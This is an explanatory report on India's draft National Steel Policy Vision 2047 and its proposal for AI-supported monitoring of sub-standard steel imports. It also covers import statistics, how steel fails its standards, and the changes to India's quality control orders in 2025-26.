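# India's draft steel policy and its plan to use AI against sub-standard steel imports

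## What is the draft steel policy, and why does it worry about imports?

In October 2026, India's Ministry of Steel opened consultation on a draft policy for the steel industry that runs to 2047. Among other measures, the ministry proposes using AI to help monitor steel imports, to discourage sub-standard steel and detect abnormal import trends early, according to Business Standard's *Proposed steel policy seeks AI-led detection of sub-standard steel imports* (2026).

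India makes more steel than any country except China. It produced 164.9 million tonnes of crude steel (the metal as it first solidifies, before rolling) in 2025, compared with 960.8 million in China and 81.9 million in the United States, according to World Steel Association figures in the Ministry of Steel's *An Overview of Steel Sector*. The draft policy also ranks India second, according to IANS's *India's draft steel policy targets 604 million tonnes capacity by 2047* (2026), though the Business Standard article mistakenly calls it the largest. India still uses only about 116 kilograms of steel per person each year, compared with a world average of 209 and 562 in China. The ministry bases much of its planning on the expectation that this gap will narrow.

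### A statement of aims

The Indian government stopped setting steel prices in January 1992 and now calls itself a "facilitator". In a National Steel Policy, the steel ministry sets out its goals for the industry and how it plans to help meet them.

The draft is a statement of policy without the force of law, so adopting it would not in itself give customs officers new powers. The Ministry of Steel published the earlier *National Steel Policy 2017* (2017) in the official gazette "for general information", kept the power to amend it in the light of experience, and framed most of its promises as things it would encourage, facilitate or take up with other ministries. Such a policy places no legal obligations on importers. Binding rules come through other instruments, such as customs notifications, which set duties, and Quality Control Orders, which require a product to meet an Indian Standard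 whether it was made in India or abroad.

In 2017, the ministry's main target was 300 million tonnes of crude steel capacity by 2030-31 (India's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March). It also aimed for 255 million tonnes of crude steel output and 158 kilograms of finished steel per person. Finished steel has been rolled or formed into products such as coils, plates and bars. The ministry also wanted Indian mills to meet all of the country's demand for high-grade automotive steel, electrical steel and special alloys by 2030-31. In 2025-26, capacity was 220.4 million tonnes and output was 170 million tonnes, two-thirds of the 2030-31 output target.

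The ministry was already worried about imports in 2017. World steel prices had halved between January 2011 and July 2015, and India's imports of finished steel had more than doubled, from 5.5 million tonnes in 2013-14 to 11.7 million in 2015-16. The ministry blamed the surge in imports for weak prices, idle capacity and some plant closures. It also said that standards existed for most steel products, but that the industry followed them so little that India was both making and importing sub-standard steel on a large scale. It proposed trade duties, compulsory certification of more products and better market statistics, to which the 2026 draft adds AI.

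### From a cabinet note to a consultation

The replacement has gone through more than one version. In April 2026, Reuters' *India aiming to cut steel emissions by 25pc* (2026) described a draft cabinet note, dated 10 March, for a "National Steel Policy 2025". That version covered about ten years, and its main news was a target for mills to cut emissions to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of finished steel by 2035-36, from about 2.65. SteelOrbis' *India steel carbon emission policy targets 25% reduction* (2026) reported that the draft would also set a capacity target of 400 million tonnes for the same year.

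The government then moved its target date to 2047, the centenary of independence and the year by which it wants India to be a developed country. In May the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, put the steel capacity goal for 2047 at 500 million tonnes. By 29 September the goal was 600 million. That day, according to IANS's *India targets 600 MT steel capacity by 2047, new policy soon* (2026), steel secretary Sandeep Poundrik told reporters that the policy would go out for public consultation in about a week. He said it would also include measures against cheap and sub-standard imports, including safeguard and anti-dumping duties. The draft National Steel Policy Vision 2047 came out a few days later than promised, and newspapers were reporting its contents by 11 October.

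The policy remains a draft. In mid-October the Ministry of Steel listed the draft on its website under general information about the sector, while the 2017 policy stayed under "Acts/Policies". On 26 November the ministry still presented the 2017 policy as the current one, and its list of recent news included no announcement that the draft had been adopted or revised. The list did include an open house on steel import issues, scheduled for 28 October.

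Neither press reports of the release nor the ministry's website menu gives a closing date for comments on the draft. The previous policy moved quickly. The ministry published a draft on 12 January 2017 and asked for comments by 23 January, according to SteelOrbis' *India unveils draft new National Steel Policy, seeks industry feedback* (2017). The Cabinet approved the policy on 3 May, according to *Cabinet approves National Steel Policy 2017* (2017) on the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in, and the gazette notification followed on 8 May. At the same pace, Vision 2047 would reach the Cabinet around the end of January 2027, but the ministry isn't bound to that schedule.

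### 604 million tonnes

The draft policy targets 604 million tonnes of crude steel capacity by 2047, about 2.75 times the present 220 million. Mondal (2026) reports the calculation in *Draft steel policy targets 604 MT capacity by 2047*. The ministry expects India to need 505 million tonnes of finished steel in 2047, up from 164 million in 2025-26, and to export 45 million. It assumes that mills would run at 88 per cent of capacity on average, producing 531 million tonnes of crude steel. For 2030 it projects 294 million tonnes of capacity, close to the old target.

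The target implies growth of a little under 5 per cent a year over two decades. This is less ambitious than it looks, because crude steel output grew by about 6 per cent a year between 2014-15 and 2025-26, according to the draft's figures in Times of Oman's *India unveils steel policy, targets 604 million tonnes (MT) by 2047* (2026). Securing raw materials may be harder. India imports about 92 per cent of its coking coal, and the ministry expects the industry's need for it to rise from 72 million to 236 million tonnes a year. The ministry also proposes more domestic mining and coal washing, but the plan to reduce steel imports would probably still require India to import much more coal.

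### What the ministry fears from abroad

Business Standard reports that in the draft, the ministry describes sub-standard steel, import surges and the circumvention of duties as serious problems for Indian mills. In September, Poundrik also raised the low price of imports. These are separate problems, but people who complain about steel imports tend to treat them as one.

Steel is sub-standard, whatever its price, when it fails to meet the standard that the law requires or its seller declares. Dumping means exporting a product at a price below its normal value, usually its price in the exporter's home market, and dumped steel can be sound. An import surge is a sudden, large rise in the volume of imports of a product, and may consist of steel that buyers badly need. Circumvention means avoiding a trade duty by altering a product slightly or routing it through another country.

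The ministry's tables show how India's trade in finished steel has changed. The figures are in million tonnes and come from the Joint Plant Committee, which collects the industry's statistics.

| Fiscal year | Imports | Exports | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 4.75 | 10.78 | net exports of 6.03 |
| 2021-22 | 4.67 | 13.49 | net exports of 8.83 |
| 2022-23 | 6.02 | 6.72 | net exports of 0.70 |
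| 2023-24 | 8.32 | 7.49 | net imports of 0.83 |
| 2024-25 | 9.55 | 4.86 | net imports of 4.69 |
| 2025-26 | 6.52 | 6.60 | net exports of 0.08 |
| 2026-27, April to July (provisional) | 2.77 | 2.29 | net imports of 0.47 |

Between 2021-22 and 2024-25, India's steel imports doubled, rising by 4.9 million tonnes, while its exports fell by 8.6 million tonnes. India therefore became a net importer mainly because its exports fell, which no system for monitoring imports would have addressed.

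In 2025-26 imports fell by 32 per cent and exports rose by 36 per cent, leaving India a net exporter by only 77,000 tonnes. By then the government had imposed a provisional 12 per cent safeguard duty on certain flat products (Ministry of Steel, 2025), but annual totals cannot show how much of the fall in imports was due to the duty.

India has since become a net importer again. Imports in April to July 2026 were 37 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025, but whether that is a surge depends on the months compared. The 702,000 tonnes imported in July 2026 were 66 per cent more than the 424,000 tonnes of May 2025, but only 5 per cent more than the 667,000 tonnes of August 2025. Exports have also been rising, and in July they came within 3,000 tonnes of imports. Business Standard puts imports for April to August at about 3.49 million tonnes, which implies about 720,000 tonnes in August,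 and reports that India was still a net importer over the five months.

Imports are small compared with the amount of steel India uses. They made up 14 per cent of finished steel consumption in 2015-16, 6 per cent in 2024-25 and 4 per cent in 2025-26. They also explain little of the industry's spare capacity. Based on the ministry's totals, Indian mills ran at about 77 per cent of capacity in 2025-26. If they had also made every tonne India imported that year, they would have run at roughly 80 per cent, still well short of the 88 per cent on which the draft's target depends.

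The case for watching imports is stronger for particular products. In 2017 the ministry reported that India's stainless steel makers were using only around half their capacity, and blamed a surge of low-priced imports. A national total can completely hide such damage. It also doesn't measure quality, which matters a good deal because infrastructure and construction use about 67 per cent of the steel India consumes.

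Not all the imported steel is cheap, either. The April to August imports were worth 36,193.9 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or roughly 104,000 rupees a tonne. India's exports in April to July fetched about 79,000 rupees a tonne, according to ministry figures reported by IANS. Freight costs may explain some of the difference, and averages do not show the bottom end of the market, which is what worries the ministry. But the gap suggests that India buys a fair amount of specialised steel that its own mills do not make enough of. The ministry accepts in the draft that these grades must stay available while the industry learns to produce them.

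China, Korea, Japan, Indonesia and Vietnam were the five largest suppliers in April to August 2026. According to the draft, more than 60 per cent of India's steel imports come from countries with which it has free trade agreements, which remove or lower customs duties on most goods traded between the parties. Of the five, only China has no such agreement with India. India has largely given up ordinary customs duties as a way to limit steel imports from the other four, which leaves its quality rules and the special duties it can impose after an investigation. The agreements also create an obvious route for circumvention, since a mill whose steel faces an Indian duty has good reason to ship it through a country whose steel does not.

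## What exactly does the draft ask AI to do?

Press accounts of the draft policy contain only a few sentences about the plan to use AI on steel imports. The news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) published the fullest account on 13 October 2026, and newspapers including Business Standard carried it. As reported, the ministry gives AI one fairly clear job, which is to detect unusual trade patterns. It is much vaguer about what AI would do about sub-standard steel, though the headlines focused on that.

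### The wording

The ministry's import strategy aims to reduce "avoidable import dependence" through quality assurance, fair trade and domestic capability. To build domestic capability, the ministry wants more investment in metallurgy, automation and research, so that Indian mills can make grades the country now buys abroad. Monitoring imports could help with quality and fair trade, but would do little for domestic capability beyond showing which grades India keeps having to buy.

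The ministry wants a "robust import governance framework" to deal with sub-standard steel, import surges and circumvention. The framework would have four elements: testing the metal itself, certifying that a product or factory meets a standard, tracing a coil or a bundle of bars back to the mill that made it, and monitoring imports in real time instead of waiting for monthly statistics.

"Advanced analytics" would support this framework, for the "early detection of abnormal import trends". The wording leaves unclear whether the analytics would serve all four elements or only the monitoring, but the stated purpose is the same either way. A trend is a property of many shipments taken together, so a single sub-standard coil would not count as one, and sub-standard steel that arrived in the same amount every month for years would not look abnormal.

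A different sentence mentions AI by name, and it is the only one PTI quotes in which the ministry connects AI with quality. The ministry promises to keep discouraging imports of "sub-standard low-quality steel", with measures "including AI-supported import monitoring and other trade remedial measures". By writing "other", the ministry classes import monitoring as a trade remedy. This is an odd pairing, because trade remedies are anti-dumping, countervailing (anti-subsidy) and safeguard duties, which a government imposes after an investigation. They respond to prices, subsidies and volumes, and they apply to steel of any quality.

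"Discourage" is also a weaker word than "detect". An importer who knows that officials are watching might choose suppliers more carefully, even if the software never identified a bad coil. "AI-supported" suggests that people would still do the monitoring, with software to help them.

Headlines tied AI much more closely to sub-standard steel. Business Standard's headline referred to "AI-led detection" of sub-standard imports. The New Indian Express ran the same PTI story as *Proposed steel policy seeks AI-supported framework for early detection of sub-standard steel* (2026), which applies "early detection" to steel quality instead of import trends. In both newspapers, though, the story opens with abnormal import trends. PTI's opening also mentions an "AI-powered governance framework", a stronger phrase than any it quotes directly from the draft.

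The two readings would require very different systems, since tracking import volumes is far easier than judging steel's quality from its paperwork. "Advanced analytics" need not even involve AI. A program that compared each month's imports with the same month in earlier years could qualify. The ministry could therefore follow the passage on import trends using fairly ordinary statistics, without learning any more about which steel was sub-standard.

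### What officials would have to observe

Steel has to meet its standard on physical properties such as chemical composition, strength, dimensions and coating. A laboratory has to take a sample and analyse it to establish these properties, and it measures strength by pulling a test piece until it breaks. Import paperwork contains only claims about the steel, such as its grade, its maker and the results on a mill's test certificate.

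Software could compare these claims with one another and with official records. It might find that the named factory has no BIS licence (permission from the Bureau of Indian Standards to mark its product as meeting an Indian Standard). That would be a good reason to stop and examine the shipment, but it wouldn't show that the metal was weak. A bad coil with a well-forged certificate and an ordinary price could look exactly like a good one until someone tested it.

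Officials can detect an import surge without inspecting the steel. They need to know how many tonnes of each product arrive, from where and when, and what level is normal. The difficulty is choosing how finely to divide the products. Suppose India usually imported 10,000 tonnes a month of a special tube, and that figure tripled. The extra 20,000 tonnes would barely show in the national total, adding less than 3 per cent to monthly imports of about 700,000 tonnes, but it could be disastrous for the few Indian mills that make the tube.

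Imports in a narrow category are small, so a single large order for a pipeline can look like a surge. Officials would also want to know whether demand had changed. If Indian buyers needed three times as much tube as before, imports could triple without taking any orders from Indian mills.

Circumvention is harder to observe because officials have to find out where the steel was really made or how it was altered. Trade figures can help. India has an anti-dumping duty on electro-galvanised steel (steel with a thin zinc coating) from Korea, Japan and Singapore, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Roadmap to Encourage Steel Industry* (2026), a reply to a question in Parliament. If shipments from those countries fell while a country with hardly any galvanising plants began selling the same product to India, officials would have good reason to investigate.

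But buyers also respond to a duty by honestly switching to another supplier, which can look the same as evasion in India's import totals. Telling them apart takes evidence of origin, such as mill records, shipping documents or the other country's import figures. Much of that evidence is outside India. Traceability would matter most for making this distinction, and a faster count of arrivals would not replace it.

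When an exporter alters a product to avoid a duty, officials have to compare imports across neighbouring tariff categories as well as countries. Adding a small amount of an alloying element, for example, can move flat steel from a non-alloy category to an alloy one. India's present safeguard duty covers both, so this change would not avoid it. A monitoring system would have to look for changes that take a product outside a duty, and someone would then have to decide whether the new product was really different.

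Real-time monitoring with analytics is therefore best suited to detecting import surges. It could also produce useful leads on circumvention. For sub-standard steel, it would probably mainly help inspectors decide what to test, so it would depend on the testing that the ministry lists as a separate element.

### What remains unspecified

PTI's story is only a few hundred words long, so it may omit details that are in the draft. The website menu on the Ministry of Steel's *Gallery* page lists the full document under "Acts & Policies". The draft itself probably lacks some of these details, though, because the ministry also kept mostly to broad aims in 2017.

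The table sets out what the press reports contain on the main practical questions.

| Question | What the press reports contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | The Directorate General of Trade Remedies (DGTR), which investigates and recommends duties, and the Department of Commerce, both as partners on duties | Who would run the monitoring and who would receive the alerts |
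| Data | A reference to "real-time" monitoring | Which records the system would use, and whether agencies would have to share them |
| Method | "Advanced analytics" and "AI-supported" monitoring | What kind of software, and who would build and check it |
| Budget | Nothing | The cost, and who would pay |
| Timetable | A policy that runs to 2047 | Any date for a trial or a launch |
| Accuracy | Nothing | How many bad shipments the system should catch, and how many false alerts would be acceptable |
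| Legal effect of an alert | A condition that duties follow evidence of unfair trade | Whether an alert alone could delay a shipment or send it for testing |
| Appeal | Nothing | Whether importers would learn of an alert, and how they could contest it |

Times of Oman adds that carrying out the whole policy would take coordinated work by the central government, the states, industry and others. None of them is named as the lead on imports.

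Which agency runs the system would affect several of the other answers. If the steel ministry ran it for its own analysts, an alert about a surge might lead to a meeting or a request for a trade investigation. If customs ran it, an alert might hold up a container at a port, where each day of delay can cost the importer money. Holding up containers calls for much greater accuracy and a quick way to correct mistakes. Importers may also care which agency is in charge because part of the steel ministry's job is to promote Indian mills, which compete with imported steel.

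No accuracy target has been reported for the system. Without one, the ministry could cite falling imports as proof that the system worked, even though imports also fell in 2025-26, before the ministry published this plan. A fairer test would measure how often flagged steel failed inspection and how often steel the system passed failed too.

### Coal, furnaces and the AI programme before October

PTI lists AI, machine learning and technical upgrades among the reasons for replacing the 2017 policy. Most of the AI uses reported from the draft are inside the steel industry. The most concrete is "AI-based optimisation of coal blends", which the ministry proposes as one way to reduce the country's dependence on imported coal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Releases Draft National Steel Policy 2047, Targets 604 mn tonne* (2026).

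Blast furnaces need coke, which plants make by baking coking coal without air. India has little low-ash coking coal, so its mills mix coals of different quality and price. Software can learn from a plant's past batches how a mix affects the coke, then search for the cheapest mix that is still good enough. Mondal reports that the ministry hopes better blending will let mills use more Indian coal.

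This is a much better-defined task than finding bad steel at a port. The plant knows what went into each batch and can measure the coke that came out, so it can soon check each prediction. Officials monitoring imports could rarely do the same unless they tested many shipments, including ones that looked fine.

IANS reports that the draft's wider digital plans include common data standards and "trusted AI", in connection with automated production. Common standards might also help import monitoring if they covered the test certificates that mills issue with their steel, but this use does not appear in the reports. The ministry also plans to revise Indian Standards and how products are checked against them. That could do more for quality than AI would, since software cannot find a breach of an outdated or badly written standard.

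The ministry had been promoting AI for months before it published the draft. On 18 February 2026, it released a roadmap on "Digital Opportunities in the Steel Sector" at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Lokmat Times' *Govt unveils roadmap to drive AI-led change in steel sector* (2026). It also opened an "AI in Steel Pavilion", where steelmakers and mining companies presented practical problems to AI firms. They wanted software to predict machine failures, cameras that could interpret what they recorded, and better supply chain planning.

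The problems the ministry and its companies presented at their stall came from mining and steelmaking, according to NBM&CW's *Ministry of Steel Invites AI Startups at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). A long account by Industrial Punch (2026) mentions "global trade" once, in a closing list of areas where AI might be useful, but includes no project to monitor imports. The ministry invited developers to test their products through the Steel Research and Technology Mission of India, a research body for the industry. The ministry could presumably test a system for monitoring imports there too, but the system would need government trade records that a steel plant doesn't have.

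The emphasis was the same at the ministry's digitalisation conference in June. Steel minister H.D. Kumaraswamy talked about reducing breakdowns, human error and accidents, according to IANS's *AI, digital technologies to redefine India's steel industry* (2026). The ministry's website lists examples already in use or under way at state-owned companies, including control of zinc coating, prediction of silicon levels in blast furnaces and, again, the choice of coal blends.

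The parliamentary reply of 31 July, about ten weeks before the draft came out, is more revealing because it covered both AI and imports. Sikander Kumar, a member of the upper house, had asked for the roadmap, budget and incentives planned for AI across the steel industry. The Ministry of Steel cited only its guidelines for state-owned companies and gave no budget. Kumar had also asked how the government was protecting Indian mills from predatory pricing and dumping. The ministry listed customs measures and trade remedies, but the list did not include AI or any kind of import monitoring.

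A 29 September preview of the policy, Open Magazine's *India's next big industrial push is steel* (2026), treated cheap imports and AI-enabled steelmaking as separate themes. The idea of using AI against sub-standard imports may have come from elsewhere in government, since customs and commerce officials also work with import data. The steel ministry's public AI programme shows no sign of a trial, a budget or even a problem statement for this use.

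The ministry already has a database to build on. Importers must register steel on its online Steel Import Monitoring System (SIMS) before the steel arrives. The second version of SIMS exchanges data with several other government portals, according to PSU Connect's *Ministry of Steel Launches Steel Import Monitoring System 2.0 Portal*, and the Bureau of Indian Standards helped to develop it. The ministry may be referring to this system when it writes that its measures against low-quality steel will "continue".

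## What is sub-standard steel, and how does India keep it out now?

A batch of steel is sub-standard if it breaks any one of the limits in its standard. To keep such steel out, India relies mainly on licensing the factories that make steel for its market. The Ministry of Steel tightened this system sharply in June 2025, then loosened it over much of the next year. When the ministry proposed AI monitoring in October 2026, importers faced fewer quality controls than they had in mid-2025.

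### How steel fails a standard

Faults in steel's chemistry are usually invisible. Steel is mostly iron, but small amounts of other elements change how it behaves. Too much carbon makes it likely to crack when welded, and phosphorus and sulphur can make it brittle. Strength also depends on how the mill rolled and cooled the metal, so steel with the right ingredients can still be too weak.

A plate's stiffness in bending varies with the cube of its thickness, so a plate 10 per cent thinner than declared is about 27 per cent less stiff. Galvanised sheet with 120 grams of zinc per square metre, counting both sides, has a coating only about 8 micrometres thick on each side. A mill could save money by applying half as much zinc, and the sheet would look the same but rust much sooner.

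Sellers can also pass off one grade as another. Grade 304 stainless steel, common in kitchenware, contains about 8 per cent nickel, which is expensive. The "200 series" of stainless steels replaces much of the nickel with manganese. The two look alike, but 200-series steel generally resists corrosion less well. A 200-series sheet labelled as 304 is sub-standard, even if it meets the Indian Standard for its own grade.

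Buyers usually rely on a mill test certificate as evidence of quality. The mill analyses a sample from each heat (one batch of liquid steel), gives the heat a number, and later tests pieces of the rolled product. The certificate lists the results beside the heat number, which also appears on the steel or its tag. A dishonest trader can change the figures or attach a genuine certificate to steel from a different heat.

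Structural steel shows how the limits work together. The Indian Standard IS 2062:2011 covers hot-rolled steel for uses such as buildings and bridges, and a Quality Control Order makes the standard compulsory. The order does not cover bars and rods under 6 millimetres thick or structural sections smaller than 50 by 50 by 6 millimetres, according to EVTL India, a certification consultancy. The table compares an imaginary 12-millimetre-thick plate with the main limits for the lowest quality class, A, of a basic grade called E250.

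| Property | Limit | Imaginary plate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | at most 0.23% | 0.22% | pass |
| Manganese | at most 1.50% | 1.45% | pass |
| Sulphur | at most 0.045% | 0.030% | pass |
| Phosphorus | at most 0.045% | 0.035% | pass |
| Carbon equivalent | at most 0.42% | 0.46% | fail |
| Yield strength | at least 250 megapascals | 310 | pass |
| Tensile strength | at least 410 megapascals | 490 | pass |
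| Elongation | at least 23% | 25% | pass |

Carbon equivalent measures how hard a steel is to weld. It equals the carbon content plus one-sixth of the manganese, one-fifth of the combined chromium, molybdenum and vanadium, and one-fifteenth of the combined nickel and copper. If the plate contained none of the last five elements, its carbon equivalent would be 0.22 + 1.45/6, or about 0.46. The plate is stronger than it needs to be and each element is within its own limit, but it is sub-standard because it could crack beside a weld, a problem a builder might never notice if the plate were bolted in place.

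The strength figures come from the pulling test, or tensile test. A strip of steel 25 millimetres wide and 12 millimetres thick has a cross-section of 300 square millimetres. To pass, it must carry at least 75,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 7.6 tonnes, before it starts to stretch permanently, and at least 123,000 before it breaks. The technician also marks a length of about 98 millimetres on the strip before the test, and that length must have grown by at least 22.5 millimetres when the strip breaks.

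Inspectors can check some of the chemistry more quickly with a handheld X-ray analyser, which measures nickel, chromium and manganese within seconds without cutting the steel. It could therefore detect 200-series stainless sold as 304. But it can't measure carbon reliably, so an officer with only this device would probably pass the plate in the table. A laboratory can measure carbon with a spark spectrometer, which vaporises a tiny spot on the metal and identifies the elements from the light they give off.

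Each of these tests covers only the piece tested. One consignment may contain steel from several heats, so a good result from one coil is weak evidence about a coil from another heat. Testing more pieces is more reliable but costs more and holds up the cargo for longer.

### Licences, marks and certificates

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) writes the standards, and the steel ministry makes some of them compulsory through Quality Control Orders. The current steel order dates from August 2024 and took effect on 2 September, according to Lexplosion's *Ministry of Steel notifies the Steel and Steel Products Quality Control Order*. The order gave makers of a few products, including pipeline plate and galvanised sheet for cars, six more months to comply. The ministry told Parliament in *Quality of Steel Import* (2025) that it had made 151 Indian Standards for carbon, alloy and stainless steel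 compulsory by April 2025.

Any mill, Indian or foreign, needs a BIS licence to sell one of these products in India. BIS inspectors visit the factory, examine how it makes and tests the steel, and send samples to an independent laboratory. The licence covers specific grades from a specific factory. Importers must buy from a manufacturer with an operative licence for the grade, so a trading company cannot make up for a missing licence, according to the Ministry of Steel's *Process for grant of Quality Control Order exemption for import of steel* (2025).

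Each consignment of hot-rolled sheet must carry the BIS Standard Mark and come with a test certificate, according to EVTL India's *BIS QCO for Hot Rolled Carbon Steel Sheet, Plate and Strip*. BIS handles both certification and enforcement of the order, and breaking the order is an offence, according to another consultancy's guide, Aleph India's *BIS QCO for The Steel and Steel Products* (2026).

Once the importer has registered a consignment on SIMS, officials can check the licence, the mark and the certificate without cutting the steel. These checks are reliable only if the factory was sound when BIS inspected it and its staff have worked to the same standard since. They work well against factories that could never have earned a licence, but a bad batch from a licensed factory or steel with forged papers may get through.

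The rule also keeps out good steel. A Japanese mill might make excellent plate but see no point in applying for an Indian licence to sell a few hundred tonnes a year. Its plate would violate the order even though it was sound. The ministry's draft policy, as quoted by The New Indian Express, refers to "sub-standard or non-conforming steel", which could cover both defective plate and sound plate without a licence. Counting every unlicensed shipment as sub-standard would make the quality problem look larger than it was.

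An importer can apply online for an exemption from the rule to bring in covered steel from an unlicensed maker. A committee that the ministry set up in May 2020 considers each application and can grant the exemption. Its members include technical experts and representatives of BIS and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade. A2Z Taxcorp's *Ministry of Steel Introduces ‘SARAL SIMS’ to Make Steel Import Registration Easier* reproduces the ministry's description of the committee.

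### A year of tightening and loosening

On 13 June 2025 the ministry extended its quality rules to the steel used to make imported products. Until then, a foreign factory with a licence for cold-rolled sheet could buy its hot-rolled coil from any mill, but now that coil also had to meet the Indian Standard for hot-rolled steel. The ministry said it was only clarifying its existing orders, and that imported products had not been on a par with Indian ones, according to Legality Simplified's *Clarificatory Order on Steel Quality Control Order*. It wanted foreign factories to follow the same rule on inputs as Indian ones.

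The rule makes technical sense, since rolling a coil thinner doesn't remove its phosphorus. It also stopped factories in Southeast Asia from buying coil from unlicensed Chinese mills, rolling it and sending it to India under their own licences.

Importers had very little warning. In August 2025 Sanatan Pandey, a member of the lower house of Parliament, asked whether the government had allowed enough time and whether it had assessed the effect on micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) that import semi-finished steel. The Ministry of Steel published his question as *Impact of Sudden Implementation of Quality Control Order on MSMEs* (2025). By then the ministry had already begun making exceptions, including one for steel shipped on or before 15 July, according to its list of *Notices & Bulletins*.

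In August the Ministry of Steel exempted products made under 202 BIS licences and supplied by integrated steel plants from the input rule. These plants make their own steel from ore, so they have less need to buy coil. The ministry relied on declarations from the companies and left BIS to verify them afterwards. It then exempted stainless flat products under three standards from the rule until the end of the year.

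From October 2023, importers of steel grades not covered by the Quality Control Orders needed a clarification or "no-objection certificate" from the ministry. This requirement let officials check whether a grade really was outside the orders. Officials could also consider a question unrelated to quality, which was whether an Indian mill could supply the steel instead.

In the autumn of 2025 the ministry began exempting selected grades from the certificate. One order, the Ministry of Steel's *Exemption from NOC for import of steel grades* (2025), exempted 14 grades for six months. Each grade had a tonnage quota, and only the final user could import it, for a stated purpose.

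On 20 November 2025 the ministry abolished the certificates on the advice of a government committee on regulatory reform. From the next day, importers could register any grade not covered by the orders directly on SIMS. This removed a delay for honest importers, but also an official's review of the declared grade. An importer who described covered steel as an uncovered grade to avoid the licence rule would now be less likely to be questioned beforehand.

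The ministry loosened the orders themselves on the same day. It suspended 42 of the compulsory standards for three years and another 13, for specialty steels, for one year, according to the Press Information Bureau. That left 96 of the 151 in force. The reform committee had wanted to keep only 37, according to a parliamentary committee's report, the Standing Committee on Coal, Mines and Steel's *Aatmanirbharta in Steel Sector and Roadmap for ‘Made in India’ Steel Production* (2026). ("Aatmanirbharta" means self-reliance.)

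The ministry extended two exemptions that would have expired soon afterwards to cover steel shipped by 31 March 2026, Kumar reported in *Govt eases steel imports, launches SARAL SIMS and extends key exemptions*. One exempted stainless flat products from the input rule. The other exempted certain steel articles, such as pipes and utensils, from the Quality Control Orders themselves, and the Ministry of Steel's *QCO compliance exemption order of listed HS codes* (2025) lists these articles by customs code.

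Both continued past March. On 31 March the ministry extended the stainless input exemption to shipments up to 30 September, according to PSU Watch's *Steel Ministry eases import rules for select stainless-steel flat products*. In April the market-data firm BigMint (2026) reported an extension for stainless pipes and utensils, because Indian supply was limited and foreign makers still lacked certificates. A consultant's notice, *Temporary Exemption on QCO Compliance for Select Steel Products*, gives the last shipping date as 30 June.

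On 27 April 2026 the ministry made a larger change, exempting imported stainless flat products from the order if they were shipped by 26 October. Their makers therefore no longer needed a BIS licence. Small manufacturers had told the ministry that they were short of steel. SteelOrbis' *India's steel ministry grants temporary exemptions from mandatory QCOs* (2026) lists four standards covered by the exemption, including IS 6911 for general stainless plate, sheet and strip, and two for the stainless steel used in utensils.

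On 20 June the Ministry of Steel amended the order itself. Its *Steel and Steel Products (Quality Control) Amendment Order, 2026* (2026) suspended two more standards for three years and another three until 31 March 2027. One of those three is IS 6911, according to Aleph India.

| Relief | Latest end date reported |
|---|---|
| Stainless pipes and utensils, from the order | shipped by 30 June 2026 |
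| Stainless flat products under three standards, from the input rule | shipped by 30 September 2026 |
| Imported stainless flat products, from the order | shipped by 26 October 2026 |
| 13 specialty-steel standards | November 2026 |
| IS 6911 and two other standards | 31 March 2027 |
| 42 standards suspended in 2025 | November 2028 |
| Two standards suspended in 2026 | June 2029 |

That summer, 91 of the original 151 standards were in force, assuming none of the five in the June order was already suspended. The number should have risen to 104 in November, when the one-year suspensions were due to end.

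Any automated check would have to account for these dates, because the same stainless sheet from the same unlicensed factory could be unlawful to import one month and lawful the next. Software trained on older records might keep flagging such shipments after the law had changed. It would need an up-to-date table of exemptions by product, standard and shipping date, which a clerk could also use.

Suspending a standard also makes it harder to say which steel is sub-standard. Without a compulsory standard, steel can be judged only against the specification its seller declared. A buyer who ordered cheap sheet of no particular grade would have few grounds for complaint, however poor the sheet was.

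### How much imported steel is sub-standard?

No failure rate for imported steel appears to be public. In April 2025, Arun Bharti, a member of the lower house, asked for details of the volume and quality of steel imports that were evading BIS standards, and whether the Quality Control Orders had reduced imports of sub-standard steel. The Ministry of Steel explained how licensing worked and said that 151 standards were compulsory, but gave no tonnage, test results or estimate of the orders' effect.

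The parliamentary committee also asked how the ministry would protect safety after withdrawing so many orders. The ministry answered that it had kept the standards related to health and safety. That is a reasonable principle, but in the reply quoted in the report, the ministry cited no test failures, seizures or accidents to show which products had caused problems.

The 2017 policy claimed that India was making and importing sub-standard steel on a large scale. Nine years later, it is still hard to say whether that meant 2 per cent of imports or 20, or whether imported steel fails more often than Indian steel. Without comparing failure rates, the ministry can't show that imports deserve more attention than local mills.

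Newspapers have used trade figures instead. In October 2026 Jagran, a Hindi daily, linked cheap Chinese steel to public health dangers and reported in its headline that imports had risen by up to 367 per cent. Its sister paper Punjabi Jagran cited government figures showing that India imported 53,271 tonnes of stainless flat products from China in July 2026, about 2.9 times the monthly average of 18,576 tonnes in fiscal year 2026.

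These figures don't measure quality, but the timing suggests that the licence rule had been holding back Chinese stainless steel, since the July figure came about three months after the ministry lifted the rule. Other causes may have added to the rise. Liu (2026) reported in *India’s BIS waiver extension benefits Chinese stainless steel* that energy shortages and geopolitical tensions had left Indian buyers short of supply.

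BIS could estimate the share of imported steel that is sub-standard fairly cheaply, by properly testing, say, 400 consignments chosen at random. If 5 per cent failed, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 7 per cent, which is accurate enough to tell a modest problem from a serious one. The sample would have to be random because suspicious steel would fail much more often than imports as a whole. The same tests on steel from Indian mills would provide the missing comparison between domestic and imported steel.

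These results would also be useful for an AI system, which would need examples of steel that had passed and failed. The ministry is proposing to use software to help keep out sub-standard steel, but it has not published figures on the size of the problem.

### The argument over strict controls

Compulsory standards are most justified when buyers can't judge the steel and other people bear the danger. Someone who buys a flat can't test the beams. A small contractor can read a certificate but may not know whether it is genuine, and will be tempted by a lower price. Licensing moves the checking to the factory, where BIS can inspect the steel once for thousands of customers.

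Steelmakers also argue on grounds of fairness. An Indian mill needs a licence for each covered product and must pay for tests and undergo inspections. The April 2026 exemption covered imported stainless flat products, so for a time a Chinese mill could sell sheet in India without the licence its Indian competitors needed. The June amendment was more even-handed, because suspending a standard frees both Indian and foreign mills from it.

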